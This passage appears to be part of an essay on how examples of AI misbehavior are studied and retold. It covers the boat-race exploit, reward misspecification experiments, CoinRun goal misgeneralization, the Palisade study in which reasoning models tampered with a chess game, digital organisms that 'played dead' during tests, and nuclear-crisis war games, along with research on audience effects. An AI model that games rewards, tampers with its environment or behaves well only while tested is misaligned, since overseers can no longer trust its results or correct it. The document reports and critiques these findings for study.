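Q*bert also did well in the press for a while. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* covered it in February 2018, and Kotaku and Piper both used it later that year. The story had footage and a well-known game, but the researchers who found the million-point trick wrote that they didn't know why the game behaved as it did. A distinction in Krakovna's retrospective may explain why the boat was more useful in arguments. She classed the boat's problem as a wrongly defined score and Q*bert's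 as a fault in how the game was implemented. A sceptic can dismiss Q*bert's problem as a bug in an old game, but the boat game's software worked as its makers intended, and the mistake was OpenAI's choice of objective.

The boat story also had influential supporters. OpenAI published it, DeepMind reused it, and the two people who wrote it up for OpenAI went on to help run a leading AI company. It's hard to say how much this mattered compared with the story's other advantages, because nobody seems to have counted how often each listed case has been retold.

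Relevance to AI risk seems to have mattered less. One entry concerns a researcher who wanted to stop digital organisms from copying themselves too quickly. He paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to "play dead" when there were signs of the test, so they survived it and kept copying quickly elsewhere. After he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, which let some of them survive the test.

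This example is a much closer analogy than the circling boat to the worry that a dangerous system might behave well only while people are testing it. But there is no footage of it, and it takes a paragraph to explain.

### A checked collection and a legend about tanks

The story of the digital organisms reached Krakovna's list through *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection by Joel Lehman and many colleagues. Digital evolution means copying programs or simulated creatures with small random changes and keeping those that score best. Researchers had swapped stories about its surprises for years, often only in conversation. Lehman and his colleagues gathered first-hand accounts and checked them. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the later copy of the list cite their paper, either as the original source or the place where someone found the case.

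Other entries have much weaker evidence. A tweet is the source for one about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. A comment on the forum Hacker News is the source for another, about a program that guessed the labels of images from where they were stored on a hard drive. Both may well be true, since the people who posted them were describing their own work, but nobody else can easily check them. The boat and the Tetris pause are fairly well documented by comparison. Both have a named first-hand author, a written account and a recording, and Murphy also released his code.

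A well-documented story can still be embellished later. One case in Lehman's collection goes back to a 1998 paper by Robert Feldt, in which an evolved program for landing aircraft applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero. Since the program was supposed to keep forces low, it got a perfect score. Using Data's *A perfect score* quotes the version that Derek Thompson wrote for The Atlantic in September 2018, in which the AI crashes the plane again and again, "presumably killing all the virtual people on board". Thompson added the passengers as a joke, as "presumably" indicates, but a reader who repeats the story from memory could easily leave that word out.

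The tank detector story shows how details can change when people retelling a story have no original source to check. In the usual version, the army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It seems to work very well, but then someone notices that the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Teachers and writers have used the story for decades as a warning about machine learning. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions and found that they disagreed on basic details, such as whose tanks they were and what the network had learned. He couldn't find a report of the experiment and concluded that it probably never happened.

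Inconsistent details are therefore a reason to look for the original, but they don't show that a story is false. Versions of the boat story disagree too, about who designed the reward and what the fire was for, but anyone can check them against OpenAI's post and clip. No such source is available for the tank story.

Branwen's essay accepts that neural networks can make this kind of mistake, and it includes a section of documented alternatives to the tank story. Ten entries in the later copy of Krakovna's list credit the essay. The copy has no entry for the tanks, but it has one from Lehman's collection about neural networks evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The researchers had presented the two kinds in alternating order, and the networks learned the order and nothing about mushrooms.

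## Later game experiments and how they were reported

A clip can't show how often a behavior occurs or which part of the setup caused it. Several researchers have used games to find out, by training many agents and changing one condition at a time. The more recent experiments use language models, which write out reasons for their moves and so give reporters more to quote.

### Stronger agents on the same faulty reward

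The boat clip did not show whether a more capable agent would have behaved better or worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training weaker and stronger agents on the same flawed rewards. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward, representing what the designers want, and trained the agents on proxies for it. They wrote nine proxies across the four simulations.

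The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. They then scored the agents on both the proxy reward and the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

| Simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
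|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the agents for average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

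An example with invented numbers shows how this raises the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 3 kilometres to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second and arrive after 111 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 27 to 28.6 metres per second, but the average journey time also rises, from 111 to 124 seconds, even if the waiting car's journey is counted as only 600 seconds.

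The switch was sudden, so an engineer who tested only small networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already checked. Every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task.

The traffic results are the most convincing of the five. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because the researchers had included political cost in that reward but not in the proxy. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they scored worse on the true reward, which measured the cost of treatment, because they used more insulin. Many patients would prefer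 the larger networks' policy, which the researchers counted as the failure.

Riverraid, the only video game among the four, gave the least alarming result. One proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. With this proxy, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could collect the proxy reward in safety. A clip of that plane would look much like the boat clip and could easily lead a viewer to think that stronger agents do worse in this game. With the other proxy, however, which put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

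Pan and colleagues found that agents gamed some proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward, but not the proxies most closely correlated with it. The correlation was negative only in the merging example.

The experiment supports the claim that a more capable agent does more damage with some faulty rewards but not others. The researchers chose the flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

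Later work has applied the same idea to models trained on human ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is, $s$ is some irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the real quality. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. A good answer with $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$ gets a reward of 0.59, while a worse one with $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$ gets 0.69. Training then favours the worse answer, even though most of the reward comes from real quality. This is a theoretical result, and it leaves open how large the irrelevant part is in any actual model.

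### The coin at the end of the level

Pan's agents scored well on the reward they received. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that went wrong even though the reward was right. Their main example was CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

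The researchers released videos of this, hoping for an equivalent of the boat clip. They also measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see, as a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident.

That baseline is high. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for the baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. A recording of one randomly chosen level would therefore probably show the agent collecting the coin, and a viewer would conclude that it had learned the right goal. A clip chosen because the agent runs past the coin could just as easily mislead viewers in the opposite direction.

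Small changes to the training levels could also reduce the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find it wherever it was. In a maze game, however, agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. So a small amount of variety in training can be enough, but developers can't assume it will be.

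The videos fit two accounts of what the CoinRun agent had learned instead, "go right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested which was correct by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it each time, which favours "go right". Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's actions and its reward estimates pointed to different goals, so "the agent wants to reach the wall" would have been a wrong description of what it did.

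The researchers also proposed a general test for when talk of goals is justified. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment. Under the first, the path comes from pursuing some reward, which gives it probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. Under the second, it comes from some fixed rule with no goal behind it, which gives it probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

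$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to a policy that walked to where the target used to be, and 0.07 to one that got stuck. The test allows evidence to count against the claim that a policy has a goal, but it becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers didn't apply it to CoinRun.

### Language models that cheated at chess

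In February 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. The group told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tried to win by tampering with the game.

The rate of attempted cheating varied with the model and the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and succeeded in 6 per cent, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only when the researchers also told them that normal play would not work. A single recording of o1-preview cheating could not have shown these differences.

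TIME reported the study under the headline "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds". "Sometimes" is fair for a rate of 37 per cent, but the first half of the headline is less well supported because it gives a cause. Every game was against a much stronger engine, so the rates can't show whether the models would have cheated less when they were winning. The researchers would have needed to include games against a weak engine to test that. Reporters had made a similar unsupported inference about the apple agents in 2017.

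The wording of the task can also be criticized. The researchers asked for a win but didn't specify a fair one, a point that appears in o1-preview's reasoning, as quoted by TIME. Most people who ask for a win at chess mean one by legal moves, so winning by other means still counts as specification gaming. But winning by legal moves was nearly impossible, so the study provides less evidence about how models behave when an honest method would work.

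### Nuclear crises as games

The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne argued in 2017 that the apple agents lacked any sense of what others believe. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he tested three language models that could at least write about others' beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

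On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one that returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven others were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures, and ten were nuclear, from a public hint to an attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

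Payne reports escalation by threshold. These are the shares of games in which each model reached an action of at least the given level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat against cities (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose one of the eight concessions. Payne found this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggested that training may make surrender hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules may also explain it. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would therefore lose ground unless its opponent backed down at least as far.

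Payne's game also offered no reward for peace. One side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas two peaceful players in the apple game could both do well. The models in Payne's game couldn't see the numbers behind the actions, but they did see the territorial balance change from turn to turn. A version in which both sides gained from a settlement would show whether the models avoid concessions as such or only avoid losing.

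The briefings also encouraged escalation. One told the models that backing down would cost them their allies. Another warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". The only deliberate choice of all-out war, made by Gemini, came in that scenario. But the briefing didn't determine what the models did. Claude opened a game of the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that the intelligence might be wrong.

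GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. A safety test that used only open-ended games would have missed this. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, with minerals, a coup or a first strike at stake, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 chose restraint. Those rounds offer a closer comparison, but he gives no counts for them.

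### What the 95 per cent counted

Most reports led with the 95% figure. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly explained that this meant 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side doing more than hint at using nuclear weapons.

Payne's count of tactical use includes every action rated 450 or above, and so includes threats against cities, which he rated 850 and 950. He also notes that a model made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Some of the 20 games may therefore have had no nuclear explosion, although Tom's Hardware reported one in each.

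Payne's own university, King's College London, used the same figure for something milder. The headline of its *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling, and the opening sentence refers to threats. The paper also supports this use of the figure, if it means games in which both sides made nuclear signals. At least one side did so in every game.

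Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave yet another set of figures, about 75 per cent for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. The paper reports tactical use in 95 per cent of games and strategic threats in 76 per cent. The lower figures may count players instead of games, since averaging the three models' rates gives 76 per cent for tactical use and 43 per cent for threats.

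Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. At least one side used them in nearly all simulations, but GPT-5.2 used them in fewer than two-thirds, so the article mixed the count per simulation with the count per model.

The rate per decision is much lower than any of these. Over 329 turns, the two sides made 658 choices. Payne counted 28 choices at the tactical level or above that had another turn after them. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11 per cent. A low rate per choice can still produce a high rate per game. If every choice had an independent one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold, the probability of at least one crossing in a game of average length, with about 31 choices, would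 be

$$1 - 0.9^{31} \approx 0.96.$$

The players' actual choices weren't independent, since escalation by one side often provoked the other. For nuclear weapons, the rate per game is arguably the one to worry about, because a single strike would be a catastrophe, but that rate doesn't mean a player uses them constantly.

Headlines about the war game simulations presented a rate found under particular rules as a disposition of AI in general. Slashdot passed on a New Scientist report under the headline *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*. "Recommending" was also inaccurate, because the models played the leaders and made the decisions. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* was more sober but made the same generalization. The Axios headline also attributed a preference to AI with the phrase "really likes".

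Payne's own language encouraged this. He called Claude "A Calculating Hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini "The Madman". According to the blog post *It's so over*, his summary for general readers described nuclear use as "near-universal". As with the apple agents, the vivid wording came from the research, but later accounts mostly left out the research's qualifications.

The OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) has the least accurate title. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament, and Payne calls it rare. The text, which the OECD's incident monitor labels as AI-generated, also credits "other institutions", although Payne is the paper's only author. The OECD classified a simulation as an AI incident or hazard, as the AI Incident Database had done with the boat.

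The coverage avoided some of the errors of 2017. Reporters named the three models and didn't confuse them with the companies that made them. TechSpot gave the number of games and turns correctly. The stories didn't rely on invented fear or revenge. If anything, reporters found the lack of horror disturbing. Payne made the same point when he told New Scientist that the nuclear taboo seemed weaker for machines than for humans. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quoted that remark after calling the results "Skynet-level aggressive". But Payne had no human players to compare the models with, and relied on the historical record, in which leaders faced real deaths and no scoring rule.

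### Accidents, roles and written reasons

The most serious omission in the coverage is that the simulation included random accidents, meant to imitate technical failures and misunderstandings. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. TechSpot took the figure to mean that the models themselves had chosen to escalate too far.

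Two of the three all-out wars were accidents of this kind. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation raised both to the maximum. The Tom's Hardware headline reported that the models launched strategic strikes three times, without mentioning the accidents. Without them, GPT-5.2's rate of all-out war falls from 14 per cent to zero.

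The accidents also affect how a reader judges the models' reasons. Before one of these wars, GPT-5.2 described its plan as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". That is a fairly accurate description of the tactical strikes it chose, but it reads as self-deception or a lie if the reader believes it chose to attack cities. Payne's paper is inconsistent on this point. The main text explains the accident, but a footnote says GPT-5.2 chose all-out war while calling it limited, so a reporter who relied on the footnote would have got the story wrong.

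Quotes from models playing assigned roles can mislead in a similar way. Payne told each model playing the second state that its leader was unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and made decisions "with bravado". In that role, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and Claude also referred to its unpredictable reputation. Both models were partly repeating their briefing, but when such lines are quoted alone, they sound like descriptions of the model's own character.

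Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive style. The evidence gives him some support. Gemini's actions matched its announcements 50 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Claude and 75 per cent for GPT-5.2. These figures are better evidence that the models differ than any quotation, because they don't depend on what the models wrote about themselves.

It is harder to know whether the written reasons led to the actions. Payne had each model assess the situation, predict the opponent's move, and only then choose an action, with access to its earlier text. He points out that the reasoning therefore can't have been made up afterward to justify the choice. But the model had the briefing and the state of the game before it wrote anything, and these could already have determined the action.

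Payne also cites a match between what a model said and what it did. Claude explained why it would threaten cities but not attack them, and in 14 games it never did. GPT-5.2 is a counterexample from the same tournament. In open-ended games, it often accurately described how opponents were exploiting its restraint, then chose restraint again. Payne suspects that the model's training to avoid harmful answers outweighed its analysis, though he acknowledges that an outsider can't prove this.

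Researchers could test this more directly by replacing the assessment in a model's reasoning with an opposite one, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the action changes over many repeated turns. If the action rarely changed, the 780,000 words the models wrote in this tournament would be a poor guide to why they acted as they did.

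## Studies of what examples do to audiences

People who publish examples of AI misbehavior usually assume that the examples change minds. Palisade Research, the group behind the chess experiment, acted on that assumption in 2025 by running a contest for such examples. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Misalignment Bounty* that the field needs more "credible, compelling examples" to raise awareness of AI risks. Palisade received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine.

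No one seems to have published an experiment that shows people the boat, Tetris or apple clip and measures what they believe afterward. In the closest study, from *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), 21 participants judged whether an apple-picking agent behaved "respectfully" in a world of separately owned orchards. The study covers how people judge an agent, but not what they conclude from it about AI in general. The other evidence is less direct and concerns single cases in the news, failures of government software, or texts about AI risk.

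### Memorable cases and stated rates

In communication research, an exemplar is a single case that stands for something larger, such as one robbed driver in a report on car crime. According to exemplification theory, people judge how common a problem is more by the cases they remember than by the rates they read. The theory predicts that if a speaker says 2 in 100 game-playing agents exploit their score and then plays the boat clip, listeners will later estimate the rate at well above 2 in 100.

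*Exemplification Effects* (2020), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), notes that scholars have criticized the use of single cases in journalism because journalists choose them so selectively. The same criticism applies to Krakovna's list, since she was looking for clear hacks.

In another meta-analysis, from 2019, Bigsby and Bigman pooled 26 comparisons with 5,480 participants. Messages with exemplars persuaded people more than messages that gave rates or had no exemplars, with an average effect of 0.26. This modest effect supports only part of the theory, because a message can persuade someone that a problem deserves attention without changing their estimate of how often it occurs.

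*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) comes closer to the question about clips. It reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, of what people infer about one AI system when another fails. In one study, all 502 participants first read that 35 to 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. Half then read that Michigan had used an algorithm for these calculations and that most of its results were wrong. The other half read the same story about a person. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the calculations wrong in Arkansas.

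The average rating was 5.44 for the second algorithm and 4.77 for the second person. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of the answers gives the standard measure of effect size:

$$d = \frac{5.44 - 4.77}{1.22} \approx 0.55$$

The effect was medium-sized, and it was just as large among participants who did better on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. Everyone in the study read the error rate, so the result can't show how much the rate helped. That would require a group that read the story without it.

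Longoni and her colleagues thought the cause was that people see algorithms as much alike. To test this, they told some participants in another study that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Participants in the human condition read a matching note about people. These are the average ratings:

| Who failed | Without the note | With the note |
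|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.28 | 4.64 |
| Person | 4.39 | 4.45 |

With the note, the remaining gap between algorithm and person was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the note came close to telling participants what to answer.

Generalizing from one system to another is also sometimes right. Benefit algorithms from different contractors may have little in common, but the boat and a chatbot trained on user ratings both learned from a proxy for what their developers wanted. Viewers learn something useful from the boat if they come to expect trouble wherever developers train on a proxy, but not if they expect the same behavior from every AI system.

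Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied bad behavior instead of error. In their first experiment, with about 720 participants, some read about a chatbot assistant that downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse to fall behind, and others read about one that followed procedure. The first group rated chatbots in general as more likely to act immorally (3.93 on a seven-point scale, against 2.74). But a human assistant who did the same thing damaged the reputation of human assistants about as much. A second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. This time, the bad behavior damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not that of humans.

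The misbehaving chatbot in these experiments had a motive, and Manoli and colleagues didn't include a version in which a badly chosen objective caused the same damage. That comparison would help show what Clark's audience took from his remark that the boat was "willing" to burn.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues tested the effect of human-like wording on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, then answered again. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain wording. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people,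 read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

A value of 5 means that the data are five times more likely if the wording has no effect than if it has one. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The measures included views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society.

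People who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether views about loss of control changed, although the warnings were about catastrophe.

So words like "think" and "decide" probably do little immediate harm in an otherwise accurate text. The result is less reassuring about the apple stories of 2017, because Hou and her colleagues changed only the wording of each text, whereas an article about an AI that "feels" it will lose gives a false account of why the agents fired. The researchers also acknowledge that repeated exposure might matter more than a single session.

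Whether people think an AI has a mind may matter more than the wording. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which people who saw an AI as human-like blamed it more for wrongdoing. The researcher warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but when participants rated each party separately, they didn't blame the company any less. It is therefore unclear whether viewers who see the boat as stubborn would blame OpenAI less for its choice of reward.

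### Headlines and talks about extinction

Critics of the extinction argument often say that it distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

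Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The strongest sign of a drop was in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

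This is good evidence against a simple form of distraction, in which hearing about one danger makes people dismiss another. It is weaker evidence about whether dangers compete for attention, because participants can rate both as serious, while an editor has to choose which to put on the front page.

Changing people's ratings is also easier than getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are campaigners themselves, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained mobilization and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The clips don't clearly belong to either kind of message, because they show a harmless malfunction in the present that speakers usually use to argue about the future.

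Speakers usually play clips as part of an argument, so a study of a whole talk is also relevant. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin and the audience. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

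The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The mean rose by only about six points. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine of whom gave a higher estimate afterward and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

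The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, and the speaker was a co-author. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to see. If the pattern is real, an inaccurate clip would most influence newcomers, who are least able to notice the mistake.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

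For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 specialists read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the participants at random from researchers with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

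Jacob Steinhardt's essays "More is Different for AI" came first, followed by Gates' own talk on what researchers think about AI and an essay by Sam Bowman. Next came works by John Schulman, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, in that order. Carlsmith's talk made the most direct case for existential risk. Participants repeatedly complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

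That last request is a point in favour of clips, which at least show something that happened. But the ranking is weak evidence about persuasion. Readers who commented on Gates and Burns pointed out that people can like a text without changing their minds, and that Steinhardt's essays barely mention AI risk. Participants also all saw the pieces in the same order with the authors' names attached, so a well-known name may have raised some scores. One commenter calculated that the difference between the top two liking scores, 5.7 and 5.4, could easily be due to chance.

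### A clear example or a trivial one

A funny clip can make an abstract problem clear, since the boat's failure needs almost no explanation. Research on exemplars suggests that such a case would also persuade people somewhat better than a rate would.

The same clip may lead people to think the problem is trivial. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. Steering a cartoon boat to a finish line looks easy, so a viewer might decide that a program that can't do it is too stupid to be dangerous, and become less worried about capable systems.

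If the speaker mentions that the boat outscored human players, which some retellings leave out, audiences are less likely to see it as incompetent and more likely to see it as good at the wrong task. The speaker's explanation therefore probably decides which lesson people learn, though nobody has tested this.

Even a clip that makes the problem clear can mislead people about how important the problem is. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, quotes an expert who made the same point about the vivid thought experiments in popular books on AI. The expert said that being easy to talk about "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

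An experiment on the boat clip could settle some of this. Researchers would first train, say, 100 agents on a similar game and count how many end up looping, so they have a true rate to report. One group of participants would watch the clip with Clark's version of the story. A second would also hear the rate, and a third would also hear a correction based on OpenAI's original post. A fourth group would see no clip. All four groups would estimate how many of the 100 agents looped and how often AI products fail in a similar way. The three groups that saw the clip would also rate how much they trust the speaker.

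The researchers should ask separately whether AI is incompetent and whether a competent AI could pursue the wrong objective, because a general question about concern would mix the two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.25^2} \approx 251$$

people in each, or roughly 1,000 in total. They should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, since exemplification theory predicts that people will remember the boat and forget the rate.

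## What conclusions the clips can support

Speakers who show the boat in a talk about AI risk rarely explain how it bears on that risk. The argument they leave to the audience goes roughly like this:

1. An agent optimised a stated score and did something its designers did not intend.
2. Developers build important AI systems by similar optimisation.
3. More capable systems find more solutions of this kind.
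4. Serious misalignment is therefore likely.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. Someone can accept them all and still expect developers to notice and correct such solutions before they do much harm. To support the conclusion, a speaker must also argue that developers will fail to do this, and the clips provide little evidence for that claim.

Even the first premise fits only one of the three clips well, the boat. Murphy's program had no stated score for Tetris, and the apple agents' zapping didn't go against their designers' intentions.

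### Failures on film

People film failures more often than ordinary runs, so clips don't show how often failures happen. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a similar complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers don't share.

They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected feats like this without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for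 an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published.

The AI anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues examine most closely is about GPT-4, which reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceive him into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Most retellings omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Retellings of the Tetris story similarly leave out Murphy's recording.

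A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a selected clip reveals about rates. Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 agents and publishes a clip if at least one of them games its score. If each agent does so independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{clip}) = 1-(1-p)^{1000}.$$

A clip is almost certain if half of all agents game their scores, and its probability is still 0.993 if only one in 200 does. Seeing the clip therefore gives a viewer almost no reason to favor the higher rate over the lower one. If the laboratory had instead picked one agent at random and filmed whatever it did, the same footage would be 100 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

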